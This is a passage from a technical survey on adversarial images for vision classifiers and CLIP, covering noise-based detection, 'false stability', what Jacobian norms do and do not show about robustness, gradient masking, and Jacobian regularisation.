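The attacks used 20 steps of PGD, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the test flagged 99.1% of adversarial images and 0.2% of clean ones for a wide ResNet. For five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6% of adversarial images and at most 1.9% of clean ones. A small classifier trained on the logit shifts also recovered most of the original labels, which gave the wide ResNet 92.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

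In Roth and colleagues' experiments, noise alone raised the probability of the original class faster than that of the strongest other class, but generally not enough to restore the original label. Dziedzic and Krishnan reported a higher recovery rate, 85%, but they had tuned their attacks to keep the adversarial images as close as possible to the clean ones. Roth and colleagues used a fixed limit on perturbation size, and their adversarial images lay well past the decision boundary.

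On a straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one, the label changed 43% of the way along on average. The nearest decision boundary was at an average l2 distance of 0.27 from clean images and 0.37 from adversarial ones, a ratio of 1.37. This is close to the ratio of 1.33 (0.57/0.43) expected in a linear two-class network where the label changes at 43%.

These adversarial images were therefore slightly harder to flip with gradient steps than the clean ones, although noise shifted their logits much more consistently. A narrow adversarial region can explain both results, while a small margin cannot. To look for such a region, Roth and colleagues averaged the original class's probability over flat slices through the image space, each spanned by the attack direction and a random perpendicular direction. The original class surrounded the adversarial image on both sides, in a shape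 they call an adversarial cone. The adversarial images were also about 13 times closer to their originals than to any other image in the data set, so it makes sense that the surrounding region belongs mostly to the original class.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) tests images with both random noise and gradient steps. A typical clean image keeps its label under noise but loses it after a few gradient steps. An adversarial image just past the boundary tends to change label under noise. One far past the boundary may keep its label under noise, but it takes more gradient steps to flip than a clean image does. Using both tests can catch adversarial images that either test alone would miss.

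Detectors that rely on how images respond to random noise have failed against attackers who knew about them. For example, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports such a failure for the test by Roth and colleagues.

### Weak noise moves adversarial embeddings less

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. Its vision encoder turns an image into an embedding, and CLIP can classify the image by choosing the class whose written description has the most similar embedding.

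Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found that weak noise moves the embeddings of adversarial images less than those of clean ones. They measured the relative drift

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

where f is the vision encoder, x the image and n the noise. They took 100 random images from each of 16 data sets and attacked them using PGD with an l-infinity limit of 1/255. With uniform noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per pixel value, the adversarial images drifted unusually little. With stronger noise their drift rose steeply, while the drift of clean images rose more steadily. Xing and colleagues call the effect of weak noise "false stability".

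Part of the effect could come from the denominator of τ. If an attack makes the embedding longer, τ falls even when noise moves the embedding as far as it did before the attack.

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair attacked images with either random noise or a gradient-based counterattack. The counterattack uses PGD to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, without labels. Its objective is the norm loss from the comparison of PGD with the power method, applied to the embedding, so it favours directions that the encoder amplifies strongly. The table gives average accuracy on the attacked images from the 16 data sets.

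| Added to the attacked image | Attack limit 1/255 | Attack limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 0.09% |
| Random noise, up to 4/255 | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| Gradient counterattack, up to 4/255 | 39.2% | 20.6% |

The counterattack is far more effective than uniform noise with the same l-infinity limit. Its l2 norm can be up to √3 times that of the noise, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap in effectiveness.

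These figures do not establish that adversarial images are more sensitive to gradients than clean ones. The counterattack stops immediately if an image drifts by 0.2 or more under the initial noise, which protects many clean images. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested a larger CLIP model on eight data sets without this safeguard. The counterattack raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 70.9% but cut accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 21.3%, so gradient steps can evidently move both kinds of image a long way.

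### Strong noise reverses the order

Malik and colleagues confirmed that adversarial images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise. As they increased the noise, the pattern reversed, and the adversarial images drifted much more than the clean ones. The same reversal appeared with Gaussian noise, with changes to colour and geometry, and with attack limits from 1/255 to 8/255.

Strong uniform noise, up to 48/255 per pixel value, also restored many labels. It raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten points. Noise of up to 4/255 had almost no effect. These adversarial images also have a recovery window, but it starts at much stronger noise than for the CIFAR-10 images that Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked with minimal perturbations.

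Malik and colleagues explain both parts of the pattern by saying that an adversarial image's embedding sits in a small basin in the embedding space. Weak noise leaves the embedding inside the basin, so it moves little, while strong noise pushes it out. Their evidence is that, as the noise grew, the embeddings of attacked images moved closer to those of clean images, until they were about as close as the embeddings of clean images with the same noise added.

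This also means that drift under strong noise is a poor measure of sensitivity. The attack has already moved the embedding far from where it started. If strong noise wipes out the attack's effect, the embedding moves back, and the drift includes that extra distance. The drift of a clean image does not. This account also fits two CLIP models with adversarial training, which pulls the embeddings of clean and attacked images together. In those models, clean and adversarial images drifted by nearly the same amount at every noise level.

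Several other defences for CLIP no longer rely on the response to weak noise alone. *FPT-Noise* (2025) found that this response separates clean and adversarial images poorly, especially in data sets with very similar classes, and instead compares the responses to noise of 4/255 and 32/255. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) uses the relative increase in drift from weak to strong noise, which also separates them more clearly. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) still perturbs the image at random, but uses the cosine similarity between the original and noisy embeddings to set the strength of a gradient counterattack.

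The weak-noise result for CLIP is compatible with the logit shifts that Roth and colleagues measured. Drift measures movement in all directions of the embedding space equally, whereas the difference between two logits depends on movement along a single direction. For example, noise could move a clean embedding by 1.0 with hardly any of that movement towards another class, and an adversarial embedding by 0.8 with half of it towards the original class. The adversarial embedding would drift less, but its logits would shift more. The two results also come from different networks, attacks and noise levels.

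### Does the Jacobian explain false stability?

Xing and colleagues offer an explanation based on the Jacobian of the vision encoder:

1. For small noise n, the embedding moves by approximately J(x)n.
2. PGD follows the loss gradient, so it searches for a path along which the Jacobian responds most strongly.
3. The adversarial image lies on this path. Random noise has only a tiny component along the gradient there, so the image is insensitive to noise.
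4. A clean image has no unusually strong response in any direction, so noise moves its embedding more.

The third step holds for both images, because random noise has only a tiny component along the gradient at a clean image too. The fourth is doubtful, because clean images also respond very strongly in a few directions, which makes attacks possible. The typical response to noise depends on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, so the conclusion requires this norm to be smaller at the adversarial image. Following the gradient does not guarantee a smaller norm, and Xing and colleagues did not measure it.

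The first step relies on a linear approximation, and the noise may be too strong for it. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested how far from an image the Jacobian's prediction holds for several image encoders in *How Local Is Local Enough?* They moved each of 1,000 ImageNet images in 2,048 random directions and recorded the distance at which the embedding's movement differed from the prediction by more than 10%, in either squared length or cosine similarity.

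For a CLIP encoder, the linear prediction held up to a median distance of 0.05 grey levels under the stricter tolerance and 0.17 under a tolerance of 50%. One grey level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 255-step scale. Uniform noise of up to 1/255 has a root-mean-square size of 0.58 grey levels, about 12 times the 0.05 limit, and noise of up to 4/255 is about 46 times that limit. Beyond the limit, the response to random noise first exceeded the linear prediction and then fell below it.

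So the drift that Xing and colleagues measured probably depends on how the Jacobian changes as noise moves the image, not just on its value at the image itself. But the limits of the linear range were measured on ordinary photographs, and the range could be longer or shorter around adversarial images.

### How the noise response can fall while the gradient response rises

A weaker response to noise is compatible with a stronger response to gradient steps, even within the linear approximation. Suppose the Jacobian has four nonzero singular values at each image, and the images have 150,528 pixel values:

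| | Clean image | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 36 | 28 |
| Spectral norm | 3 | 5 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.12 |
| Typical response to noise of length 1 | 0.0155 | 0.0136 |
| Largest response to a step of length 1 | 3 | 5 |

Random noise moves the adversarial image's outputs 12% less than the clean image's, while the best step moves them 67% more. The attack has made one direction much stronger and three others weaker. The effect of random noise depends on the total across all four directions, while the best step uses only the strongest.

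The noise response falls whenever the stable rank shrinks by a larger factor than the squared spectral norm grows. Here the stable rank shrinks by a factor of 3.6 and the squared spectral norm grows by a factor of 2.8, so the noise response falls.

A real gradient step may produce less than the largest possible response, depending on the logit gradient. If the logit gradient has equal components along all four output directions, a gradient step of length 1 produces a response of 3 at the clean image and 4.7 at the adversarial one. If the logit gradient has no component along the strongest output direction, the response at the adversarial image is only 1. The adversarial image would then be less sensitive than the clean image to both noise and the gradient step.

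The best step for the clean image in this example is 194 times as effective as typical noise, which is a realistic ratio. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that, according to the Jacobian, a step along the top singular vector moves the embedding of an ordinary image about 130 to 220 times as far as a random step of the same length. For images with 150,528 pixel values, these ratios correspond to a stable rank of roughly 3 to 9.

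The idea that attacks change CLIP's Jacobian in this way is still a conjecture. Neither Xing and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues report the Jacobian's singular values at clean and adversarial images. The measurements on smaller networks in the previous section give mixed support. On CIFAR-10, the largest singular value tended to grow along an attack's path, as in the example. But the Frobenius norm rose on attacked digits, whereas the example depends on it falling.

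At each clean image and its adversarial version, a direct test on CLIP could estimate the Jacobian's Frobenius norm from the response to noise well below 0.05 grey levels, and its spectral norm with the power method. The spectral norm would describe only very small steps, though. Along the top singular vector, the CLIP encoder had already departed from the linear prediction for the median image by 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest distance that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested. Larger steps along that vector moved the embedding less than the Jacobian predicts.

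## What comparisons of Jacobian norms show and do not show

A norm reduces the Jacobian to one number, and different norms discard different information. Two networks can be equally easy to fool even if their Jacobian norms are very different, and which network has the larger norm can depend on the norm we choose. The same problems can arise when we compare Jacobian norms at a clean image and at its adversarial version.

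### What each quantity measures

The table lists the quantities that papers most often compare, with their values for the three-pixel classifier at the cat image, where "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5. All of these quantities describe small steps from one image.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | Typical response to random noise, after dividing by √n for n pixel values | 5.8 |
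| Spectral norm | Largest l2 change in the logits from a step of l2 length 1 | 5.0 |
| (∞, 2)-operator norm | Largest l2 change in the logits per unit of l-infinity size | 7.6 |
| (2, ∞)-operator norm | Largest change in any single logit from a step of l2 length 1 | 4.1 |
| l2 norm of the margin's gradient | Fastest fall in the margin under an l2 limit | 4.2 |
| l1 norm of the margin's gradient | Fastest fall in the margin under an l-infinity limit | 6.0 |
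| l2 norm of the loss gradient | Fastest rise in the loss under an l2 limit | 1.6 |
| l1 norm of the loss gradient | Fastest rise in the loss under an l-infinity limit | 2.3 |
| Response along one direction, here pixel 3 | Change in the logits from a step of length 1 that way | 2.8 |

*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) proposes using the Jacobian's (2, ∞) norm, which is the length of its longest row, as a training penalty in place of the more common norms.

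Only the two margin rows are directly relevant to whether the label changes. The operator norms reflect all changes in the logits, including those that don't change the label, and the loss gradient also depends on the network's confidence.

### Estimating the distance to the decision boundary

Let m be the margin of the current label over one other label, and g its gradient. A small step v changes the margin by g·v. If the step has lp size at most s, the largest possible fall is s times the lq norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm. Setting the fall equal to m gives the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary:

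distance ≈ m / ‖g‖_q

The relevant norm of g is the l2 norm for an l2 limit on the perturbation and the l1 norm for an l-infinity limit. For an l1 limit, which restricts the sum of the absolute pixel changes, it is the largest absolute entry of g. For the cat image, the l2 and l-infinity distances are 0.118 and 0.083, as before, and the l1 distance is 0.125.

With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for every other label and take the smallest result. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this formula and calls it linearized robustness. The label with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 1 and "horse" by 2. If the gradients of these two margins have lengths 1 and 4, the boundary with "dog" is 1 away and the boundary with "horse" is 0.5 away.

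The estimate is exact if g stays constant up to the boundary. If the dual norm of g never exceeds L within a distance m/L of the image, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can use up the margin. A gradient measured at one point cannot guarantee this. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper limits like L over whole regions and uses them to certify images.

In some networks, the logit margin alone is enough to rank images by their distance to the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls these networks margin-consistent. The dual norm of g would then matter little for the ranking, for instance because it is about the same at every image. The paper measures how close a network comes to margin consistency by computing the rank correlation between margin and distance over a test set. Without such a check, neither the margin nor the gradient alone is enough to rank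 images by distance.

### Larger norms without greater fragility

Rescaling the logits changes every Jacobian norm without changing any label. With a factor of 10, the three-pixel classifier's margin rises from 0.5 to 5 and the length of its gradient from 4.2 to 42. The distance to the boundary therefore stays at 0.118, and the classifier is as robust as before. Yet it would look ten times as fragile if judged by its Jacobian norms, and nearly six times as robust if judged by the l2 norm of the loss gradient, which falls from 1.6 to 0.28.

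Liu and colleagues justify a penalty on the Jacobian by stating that its squared Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the linearized robustness. This bound cannot hold in general, because dividing every logit by a large enough number makes the norm as small as we like without changing the distance to the boundary. A penalty on the norm may still improve robustness, but justifying it requires a different argument.

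The scale of the logits is mainly a problem when comparing networks. Two images passed through the same network share that scale, so it cancels out of the ratio of their Jacobian norms.

Jacobian norms alone do not show which of two models is easier to fool, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary also depends on the margin. Under a linear approximation, that distance is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. An input is therefore at a distance of 2 from the boundary of a model with a margin of 10 and a gradient of length 5, but at a distance of 1 if the margin and gradient length are both 1. The first model has the steeper gradient, yet the perturbation required to reach its boundary is twice as long.

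The choice of norm can also reverse a comparison, because the effect of random noise depends on the Frobenius norm and that of the worst step on the spectral norm. A Jacobian with singular values 4, 4, 4 and 4 has a Frobenius norm of 8 and a spectral norm of 4, while for one with a single nonzero singular value of 6, both norms are 6. If a paper reported only the Frobenius norms, readers would wrongly conclude that the worst step has a larger effect under the first Jacobian.

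Even a perturbation in the most amplified direction may leave the predicted class unchanged, as in the three-pixel classifier, where it raises both logits equally. Subtracting the average logit from each logit before computing the norm removes such responses, but not those that only change logits far below the top one, such as a higher "ship" logit and a lower "truck" logit for an image that the network confidently labels "cat".

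### Upper bounds and what actually happens

The spectral norm is only an upper bound on the effect of a step of a given size, and a gradient step can have a much smaller effect, as it does at the cat image. A higher spectral norm at an adversarial image than at the clean one therefore does not show that a gradient step has a larger effect at the adversarial image. Establishing that requires computing J(x)v for the gradient step v.

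The product of the layers' norms is an even looser bound. It also limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, found two gaps in the common argument that large layer norms make a network fragile.

Large layer norms do not imply a large Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network can have layers with arbitrarily large norms and still have a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, suppose two hidden units each compute the ReLU of 100 times the input, and the output layer subtracts 100 times one unit from 100 times the other. The units are identical, so the output is always zero.

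Second, a network can have a large Lipschitz constant without being steep near the images it has to classify. If images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, some neural network classifies every image correctly under any attack of size ε. Its Lipschitz constant can be arbitrarily large, because the network can be steep in the gaps between classes that attacks of that size cannot reach.

Their measurements fit these results. Convolutional networks trained with three kinds of adversarial training had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks.

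Small norms do not prove robustness either, because the margins may also be small. Liang and Huang tested a published network whose convolutional layers have a spectral norm of at most 1. It labelled 72.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 8.4% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The best defences at the time reached 59.5%. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, its margins can fall by at most √2 per unit of l2 length, or about 2.5 within this limit, so the images that the attack fooled must have had margins below 2.5.

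### One point and a finite step

The Jacobian norm at an image measures the slope only at that point, so an estimate based on it can misjudge how far an attack must move to reach the decision boundary. Suppose an image has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1. The estimated distance to the boundary is 1, which is correct if the slope stays constant. If the slope rises to 10 after a distance of 0.05, the boundary is at 0.145. If it falls to 0.1 instead, the boundary is at 9.55. The norm at the image is the same in all three cases.

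The gradient can change in direction as well as length. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a clean image and the gradients at slightly noisy copies. It was between 0.98 and 1.00 for adversarially robust networks, 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1/255. At a similarity of 0.64, a step along the clean image's gradient is only 64% as effective at the noisy copy as a step along the copy's own gradient.

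The Jacobian norm at a single point is therefore much more informative about a robust network than about an ordinary one, for which it is unreliable. This complicates comparisons between the two kinds of network.

### Gradient masking

Rounding each pixel value to the nearest tenth before the three-pixel classifier makes the Jacobian zero at almost every image, because a tiny change in a pixel usually does not change its rounded value. Every norm in the first table is then zero, and the gradient is hidden from an attacker. But rounding gives the classifier almost no protection, because lowering pixels 1 and 3 by 0.1 and raising pixel 2 by 0.1 still shifts the rounded values by the same amounts, which lowers the margin by 0.6 and changes the label of the cat image.

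This is gradient masking, which means that a network's gradients are not useful for finding adversarial images that nevertheless exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which defences cause it by design, and an attack for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a step like rounding or because of numerical errors. The attacker runs the real network forwards and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.
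- Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run the image through many rounds of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that the gradient does not have to pass through all the rounds.

Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031.

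They also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

A model that shows none of the checklist's signs of gradient masking may still have it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the checklist as conclusive, although it does not cover every case of masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it.

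#### Masking in ordinary networks

Masking can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one marked bubble, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 for "mark" and −48.6 for "no mark". The probability of "no mark" was so small that the software rounded it to zero, and the loss gradient was exactly zero. The researchers ran the same attack with two losses, cross-entropy and the margin. The table gives the accuracy under attack of two such networks, the first trained on both clear and ambiguous marks and the second only on clear ones.

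| l-infinity limit | First network, cross-entropy | First network, margin | Second network, cross-entropy | Second network, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 64/255 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 255/255 | 64% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A perturbation limit of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero at that limit means the attack failed on some images. With the cross-entropy attack, the first network seems to become more robust as the limit grows, but the margin attack fools it on every image at the smallest limit.

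The second network, unlike the first, withstood the margin attack almost perfectly up to 16/255, even though its loss gradient was zero at all 1,000 clear bubbles in a separate test. A zero loss gradient can therefore occur in either a fragile network or a fairly robust one.

#### Small, unstable gradients

In other cases the gradients are not zero, but they lead attacks astray. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label and earns a reward if the guess is right, and half of the guesses during training are completely random. They compared a six-layer network trained this way with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10:

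| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l2 limit of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD images made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| Croce and Hein's variant of PGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square attack (random search, no gradients) | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Robustness seems to improve greatly under PGD but barely improves under the other attacks. An l2 length of 7 is an average change of about 32 steps on the 255-step scale, so an accuracy of 56% should have raised suspicion. The last two attacks probably used a tighter limit, since the ordinary network does better against them than against plain PGD, so their results can only be compared within each row. The clearest sign of masking is that images made on another network fool this one far more often than PGD applied to it directly.

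The average loss gradient at the original images was only 10% shorter in the network trained by reinforcement learning than in the ordinary network, so comparing norms at those images would not have revealed the problem. During the attack, each gradient in the ordinary network had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the previous one and a length of about 0.6. In the network trained by reinforcement learning, the similarity fell to about −0.2 and the length was about 0.1, so PGD's steps partly cancelled one another.

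Zou and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth enough, small gradients along a PGD path limit how much the loss can rise on that path. This result does not limit the loss at an image that an attacker reaches another way, such as by copying a perturbation from a different network. They likewise conclude from their experiments that reinforcement learning makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove them.

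*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One, called Hyperprior, lost its apparent robustness once the attacks were adapted to it. Another, which produces more realistic reconstructions, kept most of its accuracy, and PGD with the true gradients was the best or nearly the best attack on it. Each network therefore needs to be tested for gradient masking, and the size of its gradients is not a sufficient test.

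#### Masking and estimated distances

The same problem affects CLEVER, which Zhao and colleagues used to estimate distances to the boundary. CLEVER divides the margin by the steepest gradient nearby. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) showed that masked gradients make the estimated distance too large, and pointed out that an estimate of a lower bound is not necessarily a lower bound.

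*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method uses logits, which avoids vanishing softmax gradients, and samples many points around the image, so some are likely to fall outside a small region of masked gradients. This is a fair response to the failure in the ballot networks. It does not address rounding, which makes the gradient zero at nearly every sampled point and which the paper treats separately. The result is also still an estimate, not a guarantee.

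### When gradient norms do predict vulnerability

Despite these problems, gradient norms can predict vulnerability very well. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) trained many networks on CIFAR-10 with different penalties and kinds of adversarial training, each at several strengths. For each network, they computed the average l1 norm of the loss gradient and measured vulnerability as the share of images whose predicted label PGD could change.

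In a plot of adversarial vulnerability against average gradient norm, the points from all the training methods fell close to a single curve. The average norms ranged from roughly 50 to 200, and the vulnerabilities from roughly 10% to 30%. A network's average gradient norm was almost enough to predict its vulnerability, whichever method had trained it. The l1 and l2 norms were also nearly proportional to each other, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

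This is strong evidence that first-order effects caused most of the vulnerability in these networks. The conditions were favourable in several ways:

- All the networks had the same design, with six convolutional layers and one final linear layer, and the same data set.
- The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range, or 1.3 steps on the 255-step scale. Over so short a distance the gradient has little room to change.
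- The networks had useful gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that their approach may not explain networks with masked ones.
- Each point was an average over many images. The curve does not show that a steeper image is easier to fool than another image in the same network, or that an adversarial image is easier to flip than its clean version.

The shared design and loss probably also kept the scale of the logits similar. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that rescaling a network's weights changes the cross-entropy loss and an attack's effect on it, without changing any decisions. They also found that from about the fortieth pass through the data, the loss on test images rose while the error rate kept falling.

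The average gradient norm also depends on which images are measured. During training, it fell on the training images and rose on the test images. This may explain why *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), which is about selecting training images, seems to contradict their result. It found that adversarial training increased the average gradient norm. An ordinary network is usually very confident on its training images, so its loss gradients there are tiny. An adversarially trained network is less confident and can have larger loss gradients even if it is harder to fool.

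#### Tests across architectures

Earlier work had already proposed norms as predictors. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) used the average and the maximum gradient norm to predict how much more robust a regularised network would be than an undefended one. A harder test is to compare networks with different designs, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, did. Their measure is the spectral norm of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast the predicted probabilities change. It is the same matrix H whose top eigenvector virtual adversarial training looks for. They averaged this norm over 500 images and compared it with the success rates of two attacks on CIFAR-10:

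| Network | Average Fisher norm | Fooled by Carlini and Wagner's attack | Fooled by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 55% | 95% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 23% | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39% | 97% |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 14% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the Fisher norm and vulnerability. The network with the smallest norm is the hardest to fool, but the transformer, ViT-B/16, has the second smallest norm and PGD fools it more often than it fools any other network. A local Lipschitz estimate and a score based on CLEVER put the four networks in the same order as the Fisher norm, so they also understate the transformer's vulnerability to PGD. Zhang and colleagues discount the PGD results because training had used a different attack. But they present the norm as independent of any attack, so the PGD results should count.

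Norms predict vulnerability even less well when compared across data sets. A ResNet-18 had an average Fisher norm of 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones.

The Fisher norm ignores changes that raise all the logits equally, which is an advantage over the spectral norm of the Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues also count its dependence on the network's confidence as an advantage, but this dependence makes it sensitive to the scale of the logits. The Fisher norm of the three-pixel classifier is 4.2. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises it to 12, and multiplying them by 100 reduces it to almost zero, although neither changes the classifier's decisions.

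Averages over images can be misleading for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also report that 1 divided by the norm averages 97,686 for VGG-16. But dividing 1 by the average norm gives about 11. A few very confident images, with norms close to zero, must account for nearly all of the larger figure.

Upper bounds on the slope over a whole region avoid some of these problems. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, a robustly trained network had smaller certified bounds than an ordinary one for every region size tested, and PGD fooled it less often at each corresponding perturbation size, but the comparison involves only two networks. *Complexity Matters* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues that examined several proposed measures of robustness, including local Lipschitz constants and the flatness of the loss, and found that none was comprehensive.

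### A fair comparison between a clean and an adversarial image

To test whether adversarial images respond more strongly to further gradient steps than the clean images they came from, an experimenter has to run both through the same network with the same weights. If the network uses randomness, the experimenter should switch it off or average the results over many runs.

The outputs should be raw logits on the same scale, since probabilities include the softmax effects that make the loss gradient differ from the Jacobian. If the experimenter divides the response by the size of the output, as in the relative drift of CLIP embeddings, the results should report both the response and the output size. Otherwise, a longer embedding could be mistaken for a weaker response.

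The choice of labels also affects the comparison. At the clean image the margin may be "cat" minus "dog", and at the adversarial image "dog" minus "horse". These are different functions, so a difference between their gradients does not show that the Jacobian has changed. The experimenter can instead measure the gradient of "cat" minus "dog" at both images, regardless of which label scores higher, and report the distance to the nearest boundary separately.

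A fair comparison of clean and adversarial images requires steps of the same length in the same norm, with the perturbation limit centred on the image being tested. PGD normally keeps the perturbed image within ε of the clean image. An adversarial image often lies at the edge of that region, so the projection would undo much of a further step outwards and make the image look insensitive. Clipping pixel values to [0, 1] can have a similar effect. Trying several step lengths shows where the linear approximation stops working.

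A comparison can reasonably use one fixed direction at both images, to test whether the response along it has changed, or each image's own gradient, to compare their responses to an efficient attack. Random steps of the same length are a useful control in either case. Suppose a gradient step changes the "cat" score minus the "dog" score by 3 at the clean image and 4.5 at the adversarial one. If the typical effect of random steps also grows by half, the network is steeper in general at the adversarial image, but if it stays the same, the increase is specific to the gradient direction.

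The experimenter should fix and report the attack's stopping rule, because it affects the margins of the adversarial images. Comparing clean and adversarial images with similar margins separates the effect of the margin from the effect of the Jacobian. Failed attacks should stay in the data, because dropping them leaves mainly the images where the slope was already steep or became steeper during the attack. A useful control is to move each clean image as far as the attack did, but in a random direction, and measure its Jacobian norm again. If the norm grows as much as it does for the adversarial image, the increase comes from moving away from the original image rather than from following the gradient.

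## What happens when training changes the Jacobian

Researchers can test whether large Jacobian norms cause vulnerability, rather than only correlate with it, by training a network to have small ones. If the norms are a cause, that network should be harder to fool. The usual method is to minimise the classification loss plus λ times a squared norm of J(x), averaged over the training images, where the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

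### Computing the penalty without the matrix

The Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier has about 150 million entries for each image, far too many to compute at every training step. But a single backward pass gives Jᵀv for any vector v of logit weights, because Jᵀv is the gradient of the weighted sum of logits v·f(x) with respect to the image x.

The exact squared Frobenius norm takes one backward pass per logit. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, estimate it from one pass:

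1. Draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each of the C logits.
2. Backpropagate v·f(x) to the pixels to get Jᵀv.
3. Multiply the squared length of the result by C.

For the three-pixel classifier, whose squared Frobenius norm is 34, the estimate is 50 if v is (1, 1)/√2 and 18 if v is (1, −1)/√2. The average over all directions is exactly 34, and much of the error in single draws cancels over a batch of 100 images. On handwritten digits, one draw per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. The penalty made training take about 1.3 times as long on the digits and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

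To penalise the Jacobian's spectral norm, Roth and colleagues first find its top right singular vector v at each training image, using the power method with repeated forward and backward passes. They then penalise either the squared singular value or the squared change in the logits when the image moves a distance ε along v, ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖². If no ReLU switches between x and x + εv, the two penalties differ only by the factor ε². Either takes about as much compute as adversarial training with PGD.

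### Penalising the Frobenius norm

Hoffman and colleagues compared their penalty with two standard ways to reduce overfitting: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table gives the Frobenius norm and the accuracy on clean test images for two small networks.

| Training | Norm, digits | Accuracy, digits | Norm, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
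|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 32.9 | 98.9% | 115.1 | 76.8% |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2% | 29.4 | 77.8% |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6% | 184.2 | 80.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0% | 4.0 | 75.4% |

On digits, the network with the Jacobian penalty withstood random noise better than the other three. It also withstood PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack better than a network with adversarial training, and combining the two methods helped further. But the adversarial training was weak, because it used single sign steps of at most 0.01 per pixel value, while PGD could change each value by up to 32/255, about 0.125.

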